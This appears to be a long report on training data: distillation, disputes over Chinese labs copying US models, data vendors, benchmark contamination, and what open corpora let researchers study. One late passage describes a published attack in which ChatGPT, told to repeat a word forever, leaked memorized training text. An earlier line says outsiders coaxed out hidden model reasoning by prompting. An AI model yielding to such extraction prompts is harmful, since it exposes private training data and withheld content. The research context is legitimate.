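The error is lowest when the student's probability for each answer, *q*(*x*), equals the teacher's, *p*(*x*). If the teacher answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, a student that gives each answer half the time has an average error of 0.69, while one that matches the 70–30 split has an error of 0.61. But the student learns to match the teacher only on the kinds of question its developer thought to ask.

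Distillation also lets a model learn from tasks that are too hard for it. When all its own attempts at a task fail, the model learns nothing from them, but it can learn from each worked solution a stronger model provides.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek documented the effect with its own models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used large-scale reinforcement learning to train R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, to reason step by step. It then used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on one of the small models, so the two methods can be compared on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students.

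| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 (671 billion parameters) | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's examples | 94.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen 32B after its own reinforcement learning | 91.6% | 47.0% |

The distilled model came close to its teacher with about a twentieth of the parameters. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same examples, scored only slightly higher, at 94.5% on MATH-500 according to the score site CodeSOTA. DeepSeek could use the teacher's full reasoning because it owned the model. OpenAI and Google hid the full reasoning of their first reasoning models to prevent copying, but von Werra writes in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* that outsiders could still extract it with some prompting.

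A student model trained to imitate a teacher model doesn't learn everything the teacher can do. Von Werra's example is knowing when not to answer. A student that copies its teacher's refusals learns to refuse certain kinds of question at a certain rate, but it can't learn from those examples which facts it lacks itself. He thinks reinforcement learning might teach this, because it scores the student's own attempts.

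Von Werra concludes from the success of distillation that no company that lets outside programs use its model through an API can stay ahead for long. However much the original data cost, rivals can collect the model's answers and train on them, so open and closed models should converge. He thinks only models that stay in-house keep a lasting advantage. Companies already train large models that they never release and use them to write training data for the cheaper models they sell.

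A company using this strategy can't sell access to the hidden model, but it can still use it for its own research. Rivals who distil the cheaper product are copying a model that is itself an imitation of the hidden one.

### The dispute over Chinese companies

The strongest official statement about distillation came on September 8, 2026, in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The US agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They say the companies got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data acquired this way. Stan (2026) notes in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese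 AI firms* that this figure had made DeepSeek a global story.

Billions of tokens would be a tiny part of a pretraining corpus but could matter a great deal in post-training. Assuming an average of 5,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would total four billion tokens.

The agencies go further and call distillation the core of these companies' development. They infer this from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of the companies' effort but not of how much their models improved. Some details also look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the original R1.

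Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique, according to a November Reuters investigation that AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). At a July meeting in Chengdu, they told US officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. China's commerce ministry also said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

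The ministry's reply is partly true, since Nvidia used Qwen and DeepSeek models to write one of its synthetic datasets. But their developers had published the models' weights under licences that allow such use on certain conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, although distillation itself is not illegal.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's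 breakthroughs.

It is still disputed how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* partly supports the second view. It says distillation may account for some of the models' performance, but also describes real engineering advances, such as Moonshot's method of training a model to run with very low-precision numbers.

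The secrecy of the original training data has not kept the Chinese companies far behind, whichever account is right. Better defences against distillation could restore some of the American companies' lead if the US official is right. They would make much less difference if, as the two people familiar with Chinese developers say, the Chinese companies can produce good data and methods themselves.

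### Suppliers that serve rivals

A developer can also buy data from the companies that supply its competitors. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. The estimate is third-hand: according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data services in general, not just RL environments.

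Mercor gets about 2% of its quarterly revenue from Chinese laboratories, and AfterQuery gets at least $50 million a year from them, according to Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter that summarised a Forbes article. In November ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, linked nine US suppliers to work for Chinese laboratories. It said it had reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold coding environments to Alibaba. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.AI, and that these environments played a major role in improving two of their models.

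Mercor has published a result that suggests how much such data can help. It trained Qwen3.5-397B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, on 1,928 tasks prepared by its specialists. The model's first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16% to 27%. Mercor has an obvious interest in the result, and it didn't say that Alibaba had bought the tasks. Any serious competitor could afford a similar batch, though, since 1,928 tasks would cost at most about $4 million at the usual prices.

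Suppliers may also sell the same standard dataset to several customers, or adapt an environment they built for one customer to suit another. An exclusive contract prevents the resale of particular tasks, but it's much harder to stop a supplier from using what it has learned, such as which skills a leading laboratory is paying for and how to write a grader that models can't cheat.

Chinese suppliers don't yet seem to be an equal substitute. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an account of China's data market, describes a five-million-yuan order that passed through layers of subcontractors until the people doing the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. About 5% of the delivered data was carefully labelled and the rest was padding. Large buyers now train models with and without each supplier's data and permanently drop those whose data doesn't help. Z Finance puts the country's budget for advanced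 data at no more than about two billion yuan (roughly $300 million). This is less than Forbes's estimate for purchases from US firms alone, so either the two figures cover different things or at least one is wrong.

Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that the US government can stop sales of training data to Chinese laboratories under existing law. For now the trade seems to be growing. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win more Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

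### Theft and staff who change jobs

Suppliers also hold several laboratories' secrets in one place. On March 30, 2026, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from one supplier, Mercor, allegedly including source code and video interviews with experts. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, reports an alleged asking price of $1 million for a non-exclusive copy. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day at the time.

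No outsider has established how much training data the hackers took, as opposed to personal information about the experts. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared for its own development secrets. It had not resumed them by July, according to 茄子. Kannegieter thinks the theft may matter less for what it exposed than for showing that such attacks are possible. Buyers have less reason to pay for an expensive dataset if they expect thieves to resell it cheaply.

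Employees who change jobs carry knowledge to competitors more slowly, but legally. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. In 2023 two researchers who had helped create the first Llama model left Meta and co-founded the French company Mistral. By December Mistral had released Mixtral 8x7B, which *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes as building momentum towards GPT-4's level. A former employee can remember which filters worked but not 50,000 practice tasks, so large collections leave a company only if somebody copies the files.

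### What developers can do with public data

Rivals might not need any of these routes if public data were good enough. A fair test of public data needs fully open models, whose training data anyone can download. The results for small models are encouraging. In 2024 the DCLM group trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from its filtered web corpus, and it scored 64% on MMLU. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two open-weight models from spring 2024 trained on private data, scored 63% and 66%. Meta used 6.6 times as much compute to train Llama as the DCLM group used for its model.

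Closed developers don't disclose their models' sizes, which rules out an equally fair comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4o, also released that spring, scored 88.7%, but it was probably much larger.

Ai2's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, is a stronger example. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored about 96% on MATH, against 95% for Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which was released seven months earlier and trained on private data. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, Olmo scored 58% and Qwen 67%. Ai2 pretrained its model on about six trillion tokens and Alibaba on about 36 trillion, so differences in data quality probably don't explain all of the gap.

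Magic's efficiency comparison allows a rough estimate for larger models, including Nemotron 3 Ultra, for which Nvidia has released most of the data. Dividing Magic's advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro by its advantage over Nemotron suggests that Nemotron is about as efficient as DeepSeek's model on code and more than eight times as efficient on mathematics. These figures reflect model design as well as data, but they don't suggest that DeepSeek's private data is better.

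Restricting a corpus to openly licensed text has a clearer disadvantage. In 2025, EleutherAI and its partners trained two seven-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile. The models performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which were from 2023.

Fully open models also benefit indirectly from private data. Ai2 and Nvidia generated some of their training text with open-weight models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Anyone can download that text, but its quality depends partly on the unpublished data Alibaba and DeepSeek used to train those models.

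### How far behind open-weight models are

The best-known measurements of how quickly rivals catch up concern open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on November 4, 2026, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days by December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

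Other estimates are mostly somewhat longer.

| Source | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | A combined index of benchmarks | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 on its own combined index | 4 months |
| Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
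| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The difference between the last two rows matters because developers can build practice tasks that closely imitate a public benchmark, but not questions they have never seen. The public scores therefore probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Cloutier and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own combination of tests. They still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it.

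It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each period. In the first period, Llama 3.1 matched GPT-3.5 Turbo after about 17 months. In the second, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. In the current period, when developers compete mainly on models that work as agents, the lag was about five to six months.

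Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on one popular index and found that open models' lag behind closed ones would reach zero on that date. He did not take the forecast very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. Raschka's 93-day figure, from a related index, happens to be for the same day.

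Still, open-weight developers have caught up faster than some of the leaders expected. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, many observers, including Amodei, had thought a Chinese model this close to the best American ones was at least six months away, according to Fortune (2026).

Nearly all developers of open-weight models also keep their training data private, so a small gap between their models and closed ones is weak evidence of what public data can do. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. Comparing Claude with Kimi therefore mostly means comparing models trained on two private datasets. A small gap between them suggests that Moonshot can assemble or distil data nearly as good as Anthropic's, but not that a university could do so with public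 text.

If rivals match a skill after four months, the tasks that taught it soon lose most of their competitive value. But the company that owns those tasks can stay four months ahead indefinitely if it keeps paying to produce new private data. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, similarly argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

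### Advantages that rivals can't easily copy

All these measurements use publicly available models, so they miss any lead inside the companies. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 about 114 days after it finished training Mythos. Rivals can't distil a model during such a delay. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical papers in October 2026 shows how capable an unreleased model can be. But open-weight developers also finish training some time before they publish, so adding the whole delay to the public lag would exaggerate the gap.

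The kinds of work where closed models still lead fit the idea that expert data matters. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 ranked first for building websites, a skill with abundant public examples. Claude Fable 5 was 92 points ahead on a version of GDPval, the test of professional tasks. The points come from the Elo rating system, in which a lead of *d* points means the stronger competitor should win with probability:

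P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With *d* = 92, judges should prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time, which is a clear but not overwhelming lead. The lead may come from exclusive tasks written by accountants and lawyers, but a larger model or better handling of long documents could also explain it.

Exclusive contracts delay rivals, or developers wouldn't pay a large premium for them. But once another developer notices what the leading model has become good at, it can commission similar tasks from the same professions, so the advantage probably lasts months rather than years.

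Records of customers' work are harder to replace because no supplier sells them. A rival would first need a product that people use just as much. Open-weight developers are at a disadvantage even when their models are popular, because anyone can download and run the models, and the developers don't automatically see that use. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. However, Anthropic and OpenAI can't train by default on most of their business customers' work either. If they widely negotiated the right to do so, their advantage could last much longer.

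### Evidence that would settle the question

Anthropic and OpenAI could measure the effect of distillation without help from Chinese companies. Either could train one copy of an open-weight model on as many of its own model's answers as it believes a rival collected, and another copy on the best public examples, using the same compute for each. Private tests would then show how much of the gap the answers close. If the first copy closed most of it, the US official's account would look much stronger.

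Recent policy changes may provide another test of how much China's progress depends on distillation. *Podcast #21* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) links to posts about defences against distillation that Anthropic and OpenAI published in October and November 2026. If the defences work and distillation is the main reason for China's progress, new Chinese models should fall further behind. But the US government also announced tighter limits on chip sales to China in November, which would widen the gap even if distillation hardly mattered.

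Researchers could partly separate the causes by measuring the gap for each skill. A chip shortage should slow progress on nearly every skill, while losing access to Claude's answers should most affect the skills that developers had been copying from it. If Congress or the administration also stopped US data suppliers from selling to Chinese laboratories, the largest effect should be on professional work such as accounting and law, where the public web has the fewest good examples.

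## What closed data costs research

How much withheld training data hinders research depends on what the researcher is trying to do. A rival company can often work around a withheld corpus by distilling the finished model or buying similar tasks. These substitutes don't help a researcher who wants to understand the original model, because they don't show what it was trained on.

| Aim | What it requires | What outsiders can do if the corpus is closed |
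| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat a training run | The corpus in its original order, the training code and enough compute | Train a similar model on public data |
| Test why a model has an ability | A corpus they can search and alter, and models trained on the altered versions | Study the model's behaviour, and its parameters if it is open-weight |
| Check whether a result is new to the model | A search of everything the model trained on | Use questions written after training, or statistical tests for memorized text |

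### Repeating a training run

EleutherAI designed its Pythia models, released in 2023, so that others could repeat the training. The 16 models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained eight on The Pile and eight on a version without duplicates, and gave the models in each group the same text in the same order. It also published 154 snapshots of each model, so anyone can look up which text a model had just been trained on at a given point.

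In 2025 Oskar van der Wal and colleagues used this material to check how much chance affects training. They trained five small versions nine more times each, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the text. Most of the 45 runs went much the same way, though a few were outliers. Without such repeats, it is hard to tell whether an odd result comes from the data or from the random seed.

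Secrecy about training data probably hinders the replication of frontier models less than it hinders other research. Even if OpenAI published its corpus, a university couldn't afford to repeat the training run. But it could train small models on samples of the corpus and compare them with models trained on public text.

### Why random rewards improved Qwen

A 2025 dispute about Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math shows how hard it can be to explain a model's ability without its training data, even when its weights are public. Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter version with reinforcement learning, but rewarded answers at random instead of grading them. Its score on the MATH-500 competition problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 when they rewarded wrong ones. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers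 mostly failed to improve Llama models and Ai2's OLMo models.

Shao and colleagues suspected that Qwen had learned during pretraining to work through problems by writing code, and that almost any reinforcement learning made it do so more often. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to more than 90% during training.

Mingqi Wu and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that Qwen's training data had included the test questions. They gave Qwen the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. Qwen completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It completed none of the problems that other researchers had published after its release. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, and on these only correct rewards steadily improved performance.

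The completion test is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized many of the questions. It doesn't show how much of the 21.4 points came from recalled answers and how much from the habit of writing code. Alibaba could find out by training a small model on its corpus with the MATH-500 questions removed, but outsiders can't. Many groups were testing new training methods on Qwen models and this benchmark at the time, so the same doubt applies to their results. Ai2 later tried random rewards on Olmo 3, whose corpus anyone can search, and saw no improvement.

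### Searching an open corpus for test questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training corpus. If the corpus is open, researchers usually check for contamination by searching the corpus for strings of words from the test, such as every 13-word sequence. OpenAI used this method to clean GPT-3's corpus, but a bug left some overlaps in place. Retraining the model was too expensive, so OpenAI compared scores with and without the affected questions.

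Searching training data for 13-word runs from test questions misses paraphrases. A 40-word question contains 28 such runs, and changing only the 13th, 26th and 39th words breaks all of them. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues had a language model rephrase the test questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the rephrased questions. The model scored 85.9% on MMLU, about the same as GPT-4, and the string search found no overlap.

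Researchers can catch paraphrases with a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This takes much more computing than a string search because the model has to run on every document.

In 2026 Ari Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to search the Olmo 3 corpus and found questions with the same meaning as 78% of the problems in a Codeforces programming benchmark. They also found exact copies of half the problems in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. In a separate experiment, models fine-tuned on such duplicates improved on both the duplicated questions and unseen questions from the same benchmark. Removing exact copies of the test from the training data therefore doesn't make a score a fair measure of general ability.

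Ai2 tried to remove overlaps between Olmo 3's training data and its tests, and outsiders found the remaining ones only because they could search the corpus. Olmo 3 is therefore not necessarily more contaminated than closed models, whose training data outsiders can't search.

### Detecting contamination without the corpus

When the training corpus is closed, researchers can write a new version of an old test. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, and matched the problems to the originals in difficulty. Several families of models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop.

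Small gaps are hard to detect this way. GSM8K's own test has 1,319 problems, so for a model that answers 90% of each set correctly, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,205 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,319) ≈ 0.012

Chance alone often produces a gap of one or two points. A drop can also mean the new problems are slightly harder, despite the matching.

Researchers can also compare a model's results on questions published before and after its training data ends. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He gave GPT-4 20 of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If the date made no difference, the chance that all ten successes would fall on the older problems would be 1 in 184,756.

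So luck is a poor explanation, but He's test was informal, and the recent problems in the easiest category may have been harder. The test also can't show whether the model had memorized the solutions or had practised many problems of the same style. Such questions also stop being a fair test over time, because the next model's training data will include them. To avoid this, LiveCodeBench, a coding test begun in 2024, continually adds programming contest problems labelled with their release dates.

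Statistical tests look for signs of memorization in the model itself. Yonatan Oren and colleagues (2023) used the fact that the order of questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary. A model that never saw the file should find the published order no more probable than a shuffled one. The researcher computes the probability the model assigns to the file in its published order, and again for *m* random shuffles. If *k* shuffles are at least as probable as the published order, then:

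*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *m*)

If a model gives the published order of a test's questions a higher probability than each of 99 random shuffles, *p* is 0.01. Oren and colleagues tried a more sensitive version of this comparison on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, after planting test sets in its training data. It reliably found sets planted ten or more times but usually missed those planted once. It also can't detect a test set whose questions the developer shuffled before training. The method requires the model's probabilities for text that researchers supply, which the leading companies generally don't provide.

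Other methods try to tell whether a single document was in the corpus, for example from the probability the model assigns to the document's least likely words. Michael Duan and colleagues tested several of these methods in 2024 on the Pythia models, whose training data is known, and most barely beat guessing. Some earlier successes had come from comparing old training documents with newer outside ones, so the methods were partly detecting the date. Researchers with access only to closed models could not have discovered this.

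### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented recent case of contamination concerns SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task coding benchmark that OpenAI helped create. In June 2025 Shanchao Liang and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, gave models the description of a bug, without access to the repository, and asked which file needed fixing. The best model named the right file 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but at most 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark. Some file names are easy to guess from a description, so the difference between the two rates is better evidence of memorization than the 76% alone.

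In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorized. All three models reproduced the original fix or details of the wording for some tasks. Gemini reproduced a fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI doesn't give the share of tasks each model had memorized, so its results show contamination but not how much it raised the scores.

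The tests were also faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features it left out.

Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left 2.7 points for legitimate improvement. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called edit_only, and the model's written reasoning included a recollection that Django, the software in question, had added it around version 4.1.

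That example also shows how hard it is to define contamination for coding. The setting appears in Django's public release notes, which an experienced programmer might also remember. Knowing the software is part of programming skill, but here it helped the model pass a test that the task description didn't justify.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has 1,865 tasks drawn from public, held-out and commercial code, according to Tessl, a company that makes tools for software developers. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorization when it probed models on this benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But in a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

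### Private test sets

OpenAI's longer-term answer is to have experts write tests privately, as it did for GDPval. Crawlers can't collect questions that never appear on the web. But writing the questions and having trained reviewers grade the answers is expensive, and outsiders have to trust whoever holds the test.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how closed training data can cast doubt on a benchmark result. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch AI was holding back a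 separate set of problems as a check.

The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have got its earlier, higher score by using more computing, a stronger internal setup or a different selection of problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the answers, but outsiders who doubted the earlier score could not inspect the test or the training data.

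Mistakes in private tests are also hidden from outsiders. Outsiders could examine the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because that benchmark is public. A private test doesn't stay entirely private when it is run on a closed model, since the questions pass through the developer's servers. An evaluator can ask the developer not to keep the questions, but usually can't verify that it complied.

The ImageNet contest also withheld its test labels, but its organisers didn't sell competing models, and anyone could examine the training images. An organisation that holds a private test today could come closer to this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions before testing, and releasing the questions once it retires them. Readers could then check that the questions hadn't changed and look for mistakes in them.

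### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

A scientific discovery by an AI model raises the same issue as a test score, because a result that looks new might already have been in the training data. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the agents made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

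Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes a search in which about 950 agents spent 21 hours on a DNA database. They started with over 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), selected 3,500 systems for a closer look, and wrote reports on 20 of those. One had a known enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The row resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic called the system ART. Its scientists found that the repeats produce short RNA molecules during infection, but nobody knows what the system does, and no experiment has shown that it can edit genes.

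Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had not published its findings, but had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre told The New York Times he was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models", and said his team had known about the repeats for more than a year (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months*, 2026). *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports that Mestre says he described the system earlier, in 2022.

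Mestre told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding", according to Recul. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. But he thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's description suggested.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to such records. Mestre's work was unpublished, so the first claim doesn't contradict him. The second, if accurate, rules out his concern about training. Anthropic's consumer terms allow it to train on some personal chats, but that doesn't show that it used these. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that Mestre is giving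 up Claude anyway.

Several explanations fit the public facts. The agents may have noticed the repeats in the DNA, as one agent's notes suggest. Published research may have led them to the right enzymes. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". Anthropic's scientists may have steered the work through the initial prompt. According to Bot Mutiny, the company's technical report says the search ran without human intervention but that people directed the later analysis. Or the model may have learned something from the Copenhagen team's chats, though Anthropic denies this.

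An auditor could test the last explanation by searching the training data for passages from Mestre's drafts. The team's nickname for the enzymes, "jumbotrons", would be a poor search term because it also means a large stadium screen. Finding nothing would strongly support Anthropic, though a string search could miss a rewritten version of the drafts. A match would prove that the model had trained on the passage, but not that the agents had relied on it.

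Anthropic could also run a test that doesn't require the corpus, by giving the same prompt and database to a Claude model trained before the Copenhagen team noticed the repeats. If the older model also flagged the system, the chats weren't necessary. If it didn't, the result would mean little, because an older model is also less capable. Neither test would settle who deserves credit for the finding, because that also depends on Mestre's unpublished records.

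### What researchers have learned from open corpora

Ai2's OLMoTrace, introduced in April 2025, lets users search an OLMo model's training data for phrases that appear in its answers, which outsiders can't do for Claude. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens the model trained on and shows the matching documents, usually within about five seconds.

Scanning trillions of tokens for every answer would take too long, so Ai2 built an index in advance. The index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats, which takes about log₂(4.6 × 10¹²), or 42, steps. The program finds the longest phrases in the answer that appear word for word in the corpus, keeps the most distinctive ones, and ranks the matching documents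 by how closely they relate to the answer.

A match shows that the model could have learned the phrase from that document, not that it did. Ai2 warns against treating matches as causes. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model.

EleutherAI used its Pythia models to study how training text affects gender bias. It took several partly trained models and repeated the last 7% of their training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For one model, it did the same with the last 21%. It compared the retrained models with the originals on tests of stereotypes, such as whether a model expects a nurse to be a woman. The altered text reduced the measured bias. Because the rest of the training was the same, EleutherAI could attribute the change to the pronouns. Researchers can measure bias in a closed model just as easily, but without access to the training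 text they can't trace the bias to particular features of it.

EleutherAI also tested whether models memorize text better when it appears late in training. It counted a passage as memorized if a model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Memorized passages were spread almost evenly through training, so a developer can't protect sensitive text by moving it to the beginning. Repetition matters far more than position. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in experiments on other open corpora that models produced passages appearing ten times in the corpus about 1,000 times as often as those appearing once.

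The data can also help explain why models reason unevenly. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues (2022) gave arithmetic problems to GPT-J, an earlier EleutherAI model, and counted how often each number appeared in The Pile. On some tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. A model that had fully learned multiplication wouldn't do much better with 24 than with 23. In the later Pythia models, such a pattern became clear only in those with at least 2.8 billion parameters, and only after about 45% of training.

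All these models are much smaller and weaker than the leading ones. Models that can prove the Riemann hypothesis evidently don't depend on having seen particular numbers often. But their reasoning may depend on the data in other ways, and researchers can't run similar experiments on them to find out.

### When outsiders don't need the corpus

Outsiders can often learn enough from benchmarks, audits and open-weight models. A company choosing a coding assistant can try it on its own code, and a government worried about cyberattacks can test what a model is able to do, wherever the ability came from.

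Open-weight models are enough for many studies of how a model represents information or responds to further training. Their limits showed in the Qwen dispute, where Shao and colleagues had the weights and could train the model however they liked but couldn't determine what it had already learned.

Outsiders can recover some training data from a closed model. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It sometimes eventually switched to outputting memorized text, and for about $200 they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages. They confirmed that the passages came from training data by matching them against nine terabytes of public web text. The method therefore can't confirm passages from private sources, such as expert-written tasks or customers' chats.

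Confidential audits can cover those sources if the auditor has full access and may publish the answer, which Anthropic and OpenAI have been reluctant to promise. But audits don't suit open-ended research, where researchers choose each experiment based on the last result and need to keep returning to the data.

A developer could also offer a search service in which outsiders submit a passage and learn only whether it appears in the training data. Biologists could search for a claimed discovery, and benchmark makers for their questions, without downloading the corpus. Authors could also look for their books, which gives a company's lawyers a strong reason to oppose the service.

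## What disclosure laws and transparency scores reveal

The European Union and California require AI companies to publish a summary of what their training corpora contain. No law requires companies to let outsiders search the corpora, which would reveal much more. California's rule took effect on January 1, 2026, and the EU could impose penalties under its rule from August 2026. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that scores AI companies on what they disclose, shows that most disclosed little just before these dates.

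### How the index scores a company

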